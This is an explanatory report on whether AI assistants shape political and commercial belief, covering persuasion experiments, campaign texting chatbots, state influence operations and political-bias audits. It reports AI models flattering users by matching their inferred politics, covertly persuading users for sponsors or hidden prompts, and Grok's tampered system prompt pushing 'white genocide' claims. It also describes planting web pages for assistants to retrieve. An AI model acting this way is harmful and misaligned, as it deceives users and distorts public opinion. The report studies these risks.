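Velez and colleagues list several limitations, some of which suggest that a real attempt to persuade people would be less effective. They studied one obscure issue, and expect smaller effects on a polarised one or in a prominent election. Their payments and home-page suggestions probably also gave the assistant more chances to persuade people than ordinary use would. But a determined company could write a bolder instruction, train the model to be more persuasive or feed it biased sources. People might also have trusted an assistant more if they had used it for years instead of weeks, and if nobody had told them that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. Registered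 Democrats were also overrepresented, making up 52% of those in the experiment compared with 39% of registered voters in the three states.

### How often people bring up politics

Usage data from AI companies give some idea of how often an assistant has a chance to persuade someone. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 US conversations with Claude from one week in late September. In about one in 10,000, the user asked for advice on whom or what to vote for. Conversations about elections became much more common as the vote approached, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* provides the baseline for 2024.

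| Where and when | Elections or voting | Politics in a broad sense |
|---|---|---|
| All Anthropic products, 2024 | under 0.5%, rising to just over 1% before the US election | no figure given |
| Claude's consumer app, US, late September 2026 | 0.51% | 5.75% |
| Claude's consumer app, US, Election Day 2026 | more than 5% | about 10% |
| Velez and colleagues' assistant, August to September 2026 | 0.74% (midterms only) | no figure given |

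The 2024 figures also cover businesses that build Claude into their own products, so they are not directly comparable with the later ones.

Opportunities to slip a persuasive remark naturally into a conversation vary a great deal by subject. On the assistant that Velez and colleagues built, 4.5% of conversations were about everyday money and work, 0.3% about immigration and 0.04% about abortion. A company that wanted to shift opinion on abortion this way would hardly ever have the chance.

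A small share of conversations can involve a fairly large share of people. Suppose someone has ten conversations a week for eight weeks, and each has a 0.51% chance of being about elections. The chance that at least one of the 80 is about elections is 1 − 0.9949^80, or about 34%. The true share of users who discuss elections is probably lower, because some people talk about politics a lot and others never do, but it could easily be many times 0.51%.

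People mostly wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of Anthropic's data, also found that people preferred information to recommendations. But Anthropic found that requests for help with the decision itself were far more common in less prominent contests, such as judicial elections and ballot measures. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026), which discusses voters who use chatbots to fill in their ballots, gives the example of someone in Corona, California, who was overwhelmed by 61 candidates for governor.

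Velez and colleagues expect the people who raise politics with a chatbot to be the most politically engaged, and therefore the hardest to persuade. That is probably true of opinions about Trump. It is less convincing for a judicial race, where even someone who follows politics closely may know nothing about the candidates. A voter who asks a chatbot about those candidates will probably read the answer, and has no firm opinion of them to change.

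### Campaigns that text voters

Campaigns cannot wait for voters to ask about their candidate, so they have to buy attention. Zhongren Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods (cited in Simon 2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*). A campaign with $1 million could therefore persuade roughly 13,000 to 21,000 people instead of 10,000. The saving is useful but modest because campaigns still have to pay to find people willing to talk, even though the conversation itself is almost free.

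In the 2026 midterms, a growing number of campaigns tried using AI to converse with voters by text message. The companies that sell the service load a chatbot with material about the candidate. According to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, Convos, for example, draws on a candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points. Convos sends mass texts in the hope of starting conversations, and voters can text the number again later with questions.

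Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI", but his campaign used a chatbot to text voters as another way to make them feel that someone was listening. Such a chatbot can hold thousands of conversations in a day and record what voters care about. These records may be useful even when nobody changes their mind, and NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes campaigns using them to shape later messages. Others in the political texting industry told NPR that texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI will not improve.

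The response figures that Tadepalli quotes from one campaign support the doubters. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to the chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that targeted 100,000 people would get replies from 1,700, and 170 to 340 of them would stay that long. Even if these long conversations worked as well as the overt one about UBI, which changed the answers of 21 people in a hundred, they would win over only 36 to 71 people. Shorter exchanges might add some more, but opinions of candidates are harder to shift than opinions about UBI.

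Conventional political texts, which predate AI, also raise voter turnout only slightly, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*.

### The sceptics' case

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts the experimental results but calls persuasiveness the easy part, compared with getting someone's attention or, harder still, changing a view they already hold. Simon expects these obstacles to limit both harmful uses, such as scams and election manipulation, and helpful ones, such as talking people out of conspiracy theories or helping them quit smoking.

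Tadepalli goes further and argues that persuasion in experiments does not carry over to the real world. Participants have volunteered their attention, and their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their beliefs very strongly. The AI can write long, coherent paragraphs to someone who trusts it by default, whereas a canvasser has to win a householder's attention before the door shuts. If campaigns and intelligence agencies had a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now, but Tadepalli finds none in elections, on social media or in foreign influence operations.

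Most of this fits the field experiment well, and the low reply rate is direct evidence that people often do not receive the message. The argument about volunteers is less convincing. People who take part in a survey have agreed to spend time on it, usually for money, but their opinions are not necessarily weak. Chatbots also moved some supporters of Trump and Harris, although not very far.

### What an election result can show

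Tadepalli relies most on the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90% of that. If the advertisements had worked, voters should have swung to the Republicans late in the campaign, and the polls should have missed part of that swing. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

That counts against a very large effect, since a late ten-point swing to the Republicans would have been hard to overlook. But it is little evidence for or against a small one, because nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. If the advertisements won them one point after the final polls, then without the advertisements the polls would have underestimated the Democrats by five points instead of four. Nobody could detect that effect from the four-point error alone, because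 polls can be wrong by several points for other reasons, such as misjudging who will turn out.

The test also misses any persuasion that happened earlier. Someone won over by an advertisement in September would have told pollsters their new preference in October, and the polls would have been right about that person.

Small effects were particularly hard to detect in the 2026 election. Dickerson (2026), in *Midterm Elections 2026*, reported the day after the vote that Democrats were on track to win the House vote by about 13 to 14 points, their biggest margin since 1974, with Trump's approval at 38% in an early exit poll. National Journal's *The problem with analyzing a tsunami election* (2026) cautions that the results do not necessarily reveal what voters want beyond a rejection of Trump and the Republicans. A party in that much trouble might also spend more on any tool that could help,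 which would make the tool look ineffective even if it helped a little.

AI-generated advertisements are also a poor test of the ability that the experiments measured, because people can't argue with an advertisement or ask it questions. The text-message chatbots are much closer to the experiments, but too few people talked to them for any effect to show up in national results. The midterms are therefore good evidence that campaigns struggled to get voters into conversations with AI, but they provide little evidence about what would happen if campaigns succeeded.

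### Small shifts and growing use

Small effects can still decide close elections, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. If half the voters on a ballot measure used the same biased assistant, and it raised their support by the estimated 1 point, support across the electorate would rise by half a point. Because each voter who switches subtracts a vote from one side and adds one to the other, the gap between the sides would change by a full point, enough to reverse a very close result.

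The assumptions in this calculation favor the manipulator. The true effect could easily be zero rather than 1 point, and people's views on a measure that half the electorate was arguing about would be harder to change than their views on UBI. Everyone in the experiment also faced arguments against their existing view, whereas a company trying to pass a measure could win new votes only from people who did not already support it. The company would also risk exposure without knowing whether the vote would be close enough for half a point to matter.

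However, AI has a growing number of opportunities to persuade people. Anthropic reports that more people used Claude during the 2026 midterms than during any previous US election, and the share of conversations about elections rose about tenfold between late September and Election Day. That increase came just before people voted, when a persuasive effect would have had the least time to fade.

Campaigns have begun to adapt to voters who ask chatbots for information. A study described in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* advised them to influence the answers by stating their candidates' positions on particular issues more clearly online. It also found that chatbots often cited YouTube clips of old interviews, so an interview that few people watched might still reach a voter who asks about the candidate months later.

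## Can companies shape belief through what their assistants say?

Campaigns can try to change what a chatbot finds about their candidate, but the company that runs the chatbot decides how it uses that material. The company also controls the answers to questions people raise themselves, so it doesn't have to steer conversations toward its subject the way the assistant in the eight-week stealth test did.

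### Where a company can tilt an assistant

Companies can first influence an assistant's answers when they choose its training data. A model trained on many more arguments for one side of a question will probably reproduce them more readily. This gives developers only rough control, because they need enormous amounts of text and can't easily predict how a given source will affect a model's politics. A chatbot's answers also don't always match the politics its owner advertises. The Washington Post tested Arya, a chatbot that the social network Gab markets around Christian and conservative values, and found that it frequently gave left-leaning answers, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions analysis shows*.

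Post-training gives finer control. The company writes the human raters' instructions, so it has to decide whether a good answer about abortion takes a side. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) explains that models also learn sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, because raters tend to prefer answers that do. A company can repeat post-training for each release at far less cost than training a model from scratch.

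Changing the system prompt is quicker still, since an employee can do it in minutes without retraining the model. If the assistant searches the web, the company can also influence which sources it uses. In February 2025 someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added an instruction for its chatbot Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI called the change unauthorised (The Decoder, 2025).

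Suggested wording works differently, because the user ends up making the argument. An email program that offers to finish people's sentences can influence what they write, and therefore what other people read. Finally, a company can have its assistant refuse some requests. If an assistant writes an essay for one side of a debate and declines to write one for the other, it favors the first side without stating anything false. Timoneda points out that a user who gets no answer cannot know whether someone with different politics would have got one.

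### Grok and South Africa

On 14 May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into its public replies on X, Musk's social network. When a baseball podcast's account asked for the statistics of the Baltimore player Gunnar Henderson, Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Another user asked why it was obsessed with the subject, and Grok replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic, according to an AFP report on Space Daily. This explanation was at least partly right, although a chatbot's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence.

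xAI announced that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt for Grok's replies on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had got round the company's usual review of prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, to have a team monitor Grok around the clock, and to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where, IT-Online reports, the public could comment on every change. The company didn't disclose what happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes. Nor did it explain why anyone had made the change. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had himself accused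 the country's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people".

Less than two months later, Grok produced racist and antisemitic posts after another change to its instructions, this time to permit "politically incorrect" claims.

Users caught the May change within hours because it was clumsy. If the prompt had told Grok to make the same claims only to people who asked about South Africa, most of those people would have had no reason to suspect anything. The incident is good evidence that one person can change overnight what an assistant tells a very large audience, but nobody measured whether the audience believed it.

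### Writing assistants that suggest opinions

Researchers have measured the effect of subtler changes. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others used an editor in which OpenAI's GPT-3 suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For one group, a hidden prompt instructed GPT-3 to argue that social media is good, and for the other, that it is bad.

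People who received model suggestions favourable to social media were twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good, and critical suggestions had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of this, because participants took just 11.5% of their sentences whole from the model and the effect remained among those who spent four to six minutes on the task.

Participants' answers to a later survey question also moved towards the model's side, by 0.22 SD for the favourable version and 0.19 SD for the critical one. Although the control group had no assistant, the effect must come from the slant rather than from writing help in general, because the two versions moved people in opposite directions. Few people noticed the slant. Even among those who disagreed with the model, only 30% said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

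Members of the same team ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total, for *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that biased suggestions moved their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. That is about as far as one overt conversation moved people on universal basic income, though the topics and participants differ. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing and moved less, so new information can't explain the whole effect.

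In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions on issues such as fracking and the death penalty weeks before writing about them. Their opinions again moved towards the AI's side. The researchers warned some people about the AI's bias beforehand and told others straight afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

People may bring their opinions into line with what they have just written, or the suggested arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. About 30% of participants in the first experiment accepted no suggestions, yet their opinions also shifted, which favours the second explanation. Similarly, participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they considered.

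Mor Naaman, a senior member of the team, told Science News in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". That roughly fits 2016, when Trump won the state by about 44,000 votes and 22,000 switchers would have erased his lead. In 2024, about 60,000 people would have had to switch. Writing assistants also have the same limitation as the stealth assistant, because most emails are not about political issues such as the death penalty. The experiments measured opinions soon after the writing, so nobody knows how long the shift lasts.

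Writing tools can distort public debate even when no one has deliberately biased them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals and were then asked to edit an AI-written version until it reflected their view. They left the AI's text unchanged 77% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were AI-assisted judged the writers of those paragraphs to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek had similar effects.

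Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but warning them about it had no reliable effect on how often they edited or chose the AI's version. Telling the models to preserve the writer's position didn't help either. Röttger and colleagues reduced the distortion by having a second model pick the least distorting of several drafts, but writers liked those drafts less. A company that gives its users the text they prefer may therefore make public opinion look more polarised than it is.

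### Slanted answers to ordinary questions

People also ask assistants for information or advice, and a company could slant the replies. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Democrats and Republicans consult a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden liberal, conservative or neutral instructions. In one task, participants learned about obscure issues such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. In the other, they acted as a mayor dividing money among four services, and the model commented on their first attempt.

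In both tasks, people moved towards the model's side, including those from the opposite party. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal model cut the share for public safety by 6.6 points. People who noticed the bias moved about as much as those who didn't. However, the city was imaginary, and nearly half of the participants asked the model what it would do with the budget, so they had little reason to resist its advice.

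The instructions in that study were deliberately partisan. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) also tested a model's ordinary output. The researchers had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and of student protests in 1968, taken from Wikipedia or written by GPT-4o. All the summaries were factually accurate. On related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate, readers of GPT-4o's default version averaged 3.57 on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), compared with 3.47 for Wikipedia's readers, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. The average was 3.67 for readers of versions deliberately framed as liberal and 3.36 for readers of versions framed as conservative.

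The default framing had about half the effect of a deliberately liberal one. The effect is small, the study covers only two events, and Wikipedia has its own perspective. But the text influenced readers even though it contained no argument or false statements.

### How the assistants lean

Most audits give a model a political questionnaire and place its answers on a scale from left to right. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) did this with six models in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* and found that all six leaned left. Across 500 of the questions that most divide Americans by party, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70% to 77% of the time. That figure fell to between 14% and 43% when the question began with "As a conservative Republican", and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker was presented as a progressive Democrat.

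When the researchers asked the models who was probably posing the questions, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer that person wanted, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. A standard audit may therefore partly measure how a model answers academics. A lean towards one party's voters isn't always a fault, since those voters may be closer to the truth on some factual questions.

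Timoneda's audit is closer to ordinary use. In 7,500 scripted conversations, a simulated user revealed a political view through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The table shows the results on whether abortion should be legal, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). A reply that described both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal.

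| Model | Share of replies that took no position | Average position given to different groups of users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | mostly moderate |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | none |

An audit that scored every refusal as a 5 would make most of these models look centrist, although they treat users very differently. Claude took a position on abortion in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its replies to everyone else. Grok's positions ranged from moderate to strongly anti-abortion and were most conservative with the most conservative users. Every model tended to agree with the user about pineapple on pizza, so their restraint on abortion doesn't come from an inability to take sides.

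Timoneda had put the same questions to Grok 3 five months earlier, and it gave strongly liberal users answers averaging 9.2 and moderately conservative ones 1.9. Grok 4.3 no longer agreed with the liberals but still agreed with the conservatives. With refusals scored as 5, the overall average barely changed, from 5.10 to 4.72. Nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company intended the change.

Timoneda queried GPT, Claude and Grok through their APIs rather than the consumer apps, which add their own system prompts and may behave differently. Several of the averages are based on few answers because the models rarely took a position.

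### Neutrality and what companies promise

People who want a neutral assistant may want it to decline to take sides, give both sides equal space, give everyone the same answer, stay near the middle of public opinion or follow the evidence. These aims conflict. Giving both sides equal space on whether humans are warming the planet misrepresents the evidence. The middle of public opinion on abortion differs between Poland and Sweden, so an assistant that stays near it in each country can't give everyone the same answer.

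An assistant can influence people even when it declines to take sides. Fisher and colleagues' neutral model refused to take a position on 76% of the items in a standard political test, yet it moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on issues that liberals usually support. Perhaps the facts it supplied happened to favour that side.

The companies have chosen different versions of neutrality. OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, which it calls its formal framework for how models should behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The version in force during Timoneda's tests had sections headed "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits" (OpenAI updated the document in October 2026). Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 puts more weight on restraint. Under it, Claude should give balanced information on political questions and generally avoid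 volunteering political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. xAI's stated aim is for Grok to seek the truth.

In Timoneda's data, each company falls short of its own standard. GPT-5.5 would discuss abortion with everyone, but it firmly agreed with strongly liberal users and offered strongly conservative ones a compromise. Claude's answers were even-handed, but it answered some users more often than others. Although the facts about climate change are the same for every user, Grok's answers averaged 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it had no information about the user, and 6.8 when the user was strongly sceptical.

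A company could break its promise in this way without noticing. Neither the Model Spec nor Anthropic's published test of even-handedness covers how a model should treat someone whose politics it has inferred. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests OpenAI has released to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. Such tests can show where a model breaks the company's rules, but not whether those rules are fair.

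### Do assistants favour their makers?

An AI company has opinions about regulation, copyright and its competitors, and could profit more from slanting its assistant's answers on those subjects than on abortion. There is little evidence on whether any company does this. Timoneda used GPT-5.5 and Claude to score the models' replies and checked that the results held with either one alone, which guards against a scoring model favouring replies from its own maker's model. This checks the scoring but does not test what the assistants tell users about OpenAI or Anthropic.

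The known cases all concern Grok. One was the February 2025 instruction that protected Musk from criticism. Then, in July, xAI acknowledged that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said on the subject. According to xAI, nobody had instructed it to do this. The model had identified itself as xAI's product and searched for the company's view, so a maker's opinions can get into an assistant's answers without any instruction.

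### Advertising and outside influence

A company may also tilt its assistant because someone pays it to. Running the models is expensive, and AI companies have begun to experiment with advertising in chatbots. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) notes that industry figures had earlier called such advertising "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort", and tests how much influence an advertiser could gain.

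In their experiments, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The last column shows how well people could afterwards pick out the promoted books, with a score of zero for anyone who had noticed no bias.

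| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

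Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference to sales of the sponsored books, but instructing the models to persuade nearly tripled them. Praise for these books seems to have mattered less than how the models described the others. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when a model attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. The models chose these tactics themselves, so the tactics may not have caused the sponsored choices.

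Salvi and colleagues found no statistically significant reduction in sponsored choices from labels, but their data don't rule out a reduction of as much as 12 percentage points. The stakes were also low. Depending on the group, 61% to 70% of participants said they would rather have a dollar than the book they had just picked, although the books cost $7.40 on average. People who care that little about a choice are easy to steer, and they might be harder to steer on a larger decision, such as choosing a mortgage.

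When OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT says. If OpenAI keeps that promise, its advertisements should work more like the neutral placement in the experiment than like the persuading chatbot. If OpenAI broke it, users would struggle to tell, since even people the researchers had warned often failed to identify the promoted books.

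Firms and politicians can also try to influence an assistant without paying the AI company, by changing what the assistant finds online. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, the practice of getting web pages to rank highly in search results. The study that advised Democrats to spell out their candidates' positions online recommended a harmless version, since voters benefit when a chatbot can find out where a candidate stands. But a firm could also publish dozens of flattering pages about itself under different names, and an assistant might treat them as independent sources. The AI company can counter this by being stricter about which sites its assistant relies on, but its choice of whom to trust also tilts the answers.

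## How do states use AI to shape belief?

Governments can try to shape belief by filling the web with material that AI assistants will find, passing laws about what a model may say, or using AI to run their own propaganda abroad. The first two interfere with an AI company's decision about which sources its assistant relies on. Each method needs different evidence to show that it works, though commentators often lump them together. To succeed, a fake journalist used for propaganda has to get past an editor, a planted web page has to turn up in a chatbot's answer, and a content law mainly has to bind companies.

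### What AI does in an influence operation

An influence operation is a coordinated campaign to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Much of the public evidence about how these operations use AI comes from OpenAI, which bans the accounts involved and reports publicly on their activity. OpenAI has exposed 30 operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

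Operators now use AI at most steps of an influence operation. An Israeli operation used it to invent personas and write biographies for its fake accounts, Michigan Public (2024) reported. AI also helps operators write in languages they speak badly. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes Russian speakers who used ChatGPT to produce articles in Argentinian Spanish defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina. Other accounts in the network then generated comments on those articles to make it look as if ordinary people cared.

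Good translation removes the language mistakes that often reveal a foreign influence campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, whose promoters told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. They apparently took less care with the articles on the institute's website, which did not come from ChatGPT. One referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. Germans called that government the traffic-light coalition after its parties' colours.

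AI-written text has giveaways. Many readers associate em-dashes with chatbots, so some operators asked ChatGPT to avoid them. Someone had removed the dashes from one article published by a news site in Ghana, leaving garbled sentences.

Getting people to read AI-generated material is still the hard part. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, told Michigan Public in 2024 that AI helps with volume and translation but that operators will struggle without a credible way to distribute their content. A user from Rybar, a Russian network, later generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them posted by different accounts. The most-seen tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-seen had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The same model wrote both, so audience size probably mattered far more than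 the writing.

### Russia's fake research centre and Iran's fake journalists

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* disclosed two campaigns that had found better ways to reach people. The Russian campaign aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but also to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Its operators appear to have used an invented person named Mia Clark to control a "Social Research Center" supposedly devoted to the Indian diaspora in the region. The centre hired local researchers who seem not to have known they were working for Russians, and much of what it published was their own honest work (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

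The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, but also to forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of the claims in these forgeries and recordings spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

One of those reports described the campaign's greatest success, which began in May 2026 when the operators posed as the regional education authority and emailed schools in Lima. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, who led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that at least one school held such an event, and a Polish site picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians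 and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the US-Iran war and to write pitches to editors under the names of seven fake journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under those names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The UK-based Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 of them. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone liked or answered. OpenAI thought the campaign looked like the work of a commercial firm hired to run it, but could not identify the firm, so the Iranian state's role is unproven.

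AI helped in a different way in each case. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that it let the Iranians write English good enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which they would have struggled to do a few years earlier. The Russians used it mostly to get through the paperwork, and it helped get them caught. The Lima hoax required writing a plausible email and recognizing that an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians could be exploited, and propagandists could do both long before ChatGPT.

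### China's "cyber special operations"

The best-documented Chinese case began in mid-October 2025, when a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. Takaichi had criticised human rights abuses in Inner Mongolia. The plan was to spread negative comments about her, accuse her of far-right sympathies, stir up anger over American tariffs and complain to Japanese politicians while posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to help. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead despite the refusal.

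OpenAI then searched for the campaign online and found its hashtag on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv, along with matching memes and videos. One YouTube channel had posted several versions of a video about Takaichi, none with more than four views. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. Platforms may have removed more successful posts, since the user reported losing almost 200 accounts in the first few days.

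The campaign was part of a much larger effort that the user called "cyber special operations". The reports mentioned 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the teams' own computers. Outsiders cannot check all of this. If the claim about local models is right, a foreign AI company could neither notice nor refuse such requests.

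The larger effort also looks weak as persuasion. In one update, the user counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 got over 300 shares or comments. But many of the tactics were meant to silence dissidents. Operators spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, with pictures of a gravestone. They also claimed to have provoked another dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then reported Hui's replies thousands of times. When OpenAI checked, X had restricted Hui's account. If dissidents stop posting under this kind of pressure, their readers no longer hear from them, even though the dissidents haven't changed their minds.

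China-origin operators have also tried to influence opinion about AI itself. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes one campaign that played on Americans' worries about data centres and energy prices, and another that falsely claimed hackers had obtained ChatGPT users' data. Neither seems to have spread much. OpenAI has an interest in how the first campaign is seen, because it wants to build data centres and would benefit if people associated opposition to them with Beijing. OpenAI itself says that the data-centre campaign exploited concerns the public already had.

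### What the Breakout Scale measures

OpenAI grades these operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised before joining the company. Grades run from one to six, depending on how far the material spreads from where the operators first posted it.

| Category | How far the operation spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Chinese claims about leaked ChatGPT data, 2026 |
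| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading further | Iranian social media comments, 2026 |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Rybar; the International Burke Institute (lower end) |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Articles by Iran's fake journalists, 2026 |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people | Russia's campaign in Latin America, 2026 |
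| 6 | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | Russia's leak of Democratic Party emails, 2016 |

*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) explicitly tracks potential impact. Investigators who find a live operation usually cannot poll its audience before and after, and they don't know what the operators wanted. They can see whether the message reached new communities, which has to happen before it can change beliefs there. Raw audience figures do not measure impact either. As many as 126 million Americans could have seen posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency on Facebook between 2015 and 2017, but that figure does not show how many cared.

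An operation can be put in a high category without having persuaded many people. OpenAI put the Latin American campaign in Category 5, its first in that category, because one politician responded to a story the campaign had planted. That politician was on the far right and may well have disliked admirers of Bandera already. Finding out whether the story changed anyone's view of Ukraine would require a survey in Peru or Poland.

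Ratings of influence operations can also depend on what the operators claim about themselves. OpenAI had put one operation in Category 3, largely because it appeared to have partnerships with media organisations, but later concluded that the partnerships were probably fictional (OpenAI, 2025). The main X account for the operation's brand had 172 followers.

The scale can also underrate campaigns. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits campaigns that need to go viral but misses those that don't, such as ones that use fake people to slowly make friends in an online community. A campaign that won the confidence of 50 legislative aides would rank near the bottom.

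None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above 2 on the scale, which Tadepalli cites as evidence that AI influence operations fail. That evidence is out of date, because later operations have reached 4 and 5. But the operations that spread furthest did so by getting stories into real news outlets, and OpenAI says they closely resembled complex operations from before AI. The newer cases therefore support Tadepalli's argument in another way, because the ability to generate unlimited text has not yet given people a reason to listen to fake accounts.

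All of this evidence comes from detected operations, and OpenAI sees only the work that operators do with its models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an operation that Anthropic exposed to an actor whose earlier campaign had used ChatGPT, so operators do move between companies. Operators who write up their covert work in ChatGPT are also probably less careful than average. The disclosures are therefore good evidence of what operators do with AI, but not of how often they succeed.

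### Planting material for models to find

A propagandist whose website attracts few readers may still reach people through chatbots that draw on its pages. The pages might end up in a model's training data, which would take a long time and be hard to undo, or an assistant might find them in a web search within hours of publication.

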